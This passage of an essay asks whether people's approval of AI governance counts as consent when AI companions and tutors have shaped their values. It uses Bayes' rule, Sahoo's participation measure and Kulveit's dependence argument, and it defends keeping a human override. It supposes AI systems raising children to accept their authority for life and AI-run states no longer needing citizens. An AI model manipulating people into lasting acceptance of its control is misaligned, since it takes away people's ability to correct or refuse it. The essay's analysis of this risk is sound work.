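One objection to the consent argument is that every upbringing shapes values. Parents and states both teach children to respect their authority. If approval shaped by upbringing didn't count as consent, no adult could consent to anything.

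The objection defeats any argument that treats influence alone as the problem. The usual replies are that children raised by people have many influences and a chance to escape them. A boy whose father praises the king may hear his aunt mock the king, and once he grows up, his father can no longer punish him. AI could remove both protections if the same few models tutored him, kept him company and were later used to decide his benefit claims. But this is a difference of degree, and some human upbringings also lack these protections. A child in a closed religious community, for example, may hear fewer dissenting voices than a child who uses three chatbots.

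AI control would also differ from parenthood in how it ends. Parents normally give up their authority as their children become adults, and good parents prepare them for that. Every parent influences a child's values, but a system that raised children to accept its authority for life would be closer to what Lewis feared.

Another objection is that if an AI system governs fairly and well, children who learn to trust it have learned something true. A teacher who explains that vaccines work also wants her pupils to believe her, and that doesn't make their belief any less sound.

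The strength of this objection depends on whether people would have withheld their approval if the AI had governed badly. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, makes this precise:

odds that it governs well, given approval = earlier odds × (chance of approval if it governs well ÷ chance of approval if it governs badly)

As an illustration, suppose an outside observer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that an AI system governs well. If 90% of people would approve of a good system and 30% would approve of a bad one, their approval should raise the observer's estimate to 75%. If their AI companions had raised them so that 85% would approve even of a bad system, the estimate would rise only to about 51%. An upbringing that makes people almost as likely to approve of a bad system as a good one makes their approval almost worthless as evidence, even when the AI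 deserves it.

A trustworthy AI could avoid much of this problem by teaching children to find its mistakes and telling them what its critics think. Even then, trust alone would not justify giving it irreversible control.

If people keep the power to overrule AI, they will sometimes use it when the AI is correct. If a system allocates scarce hospital beds better than ministers do, a minister's override could kill someone. Defenders of human control have to accept some harm of this kind. They can reply that nobody knows in advance whether a system will still be trustworthy after decades of updates, and that a society that has given up its override can't correct a wrong guess.

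### Whether people would notice the loss

If cultural loss is "self-concealing", as Sahoo puts it, people may consent too readily. Someone who has always confided in a chatbot may not miss having an uncle to confide in. Her consent will then reveal little about what she has lost.

However, young Americans' growing anger at AI shows that people can notice such changes as they happen. The claim is more plausible for people born after a change than for those who lived through it.

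The participation measure that Sahoo proposes depends on how people divide their social time, not on whether they feel a loss:

participation = time with people ÷ (time with people + time with AI)

A teenager who spends three hours a day with friends and family and one hour with a chatbot scores 0.75. If a country's score on such a measure fell by more than a set amount within a year, regulators would have to review the AI products responsible, and the companies would have to prove their products weren't harmful. The measure counts an hour with a bully the same as an hour with a friend.

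Sahoo would also require companies to get approval before releasing new kinds of companion. Citizens' assemblies chosen by lot would set the limits, but in 2060 many of their members will have grown up with companions, so the assemblies face the problem they are supposed to solve. Sahoo acknowledges that a community might legitimately choose more AI, even though his measures counted this as a loss. He would respect that choice but keep the institutions the community would need to reverse it, and he admits that this doesn't fully resolve the tension.

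### Whether later generations could still refuse

Later generations have often rejected what adults taught them. Children who had idealised the American president grew up to see mass protests against a president's war, and laws against German-language schooling made some German Americans identify more strongly as German. People who grow up with AI may also turn against it, whatever their companions taught them. Their approval at 20 matters less if they can still change their minds at 40 and act on it.

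In the past, rulers usually needed the people they had indoctrinated. An autocrat who needs engineers has to teach children to reason, and some of them will use that skill to question the autocrat's rule. Kulveit and colleagues argue that rulers' dependence on their people pushed South Korea and Taiwan to invest in education and the rule of law, which helped both become democracies after about two generations.

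A government that runs on AI labour wouldn't need to take that risk. Even if its citizens saw through everything their toys and tutors had taught them, a general strike would do little to a state that doesn't need their work.

A society that wanted its acceptance of AI to count as consent would have to keep refusal possible in practice. It might return some decisions to human officials for one year in every ten, then vote on whether to give them back to the AI. This would be expensive, and the officials would make mistakes the AI would have avoided. But it would keep people trained to do the work and give each generation some experience of the alternative before it votes.
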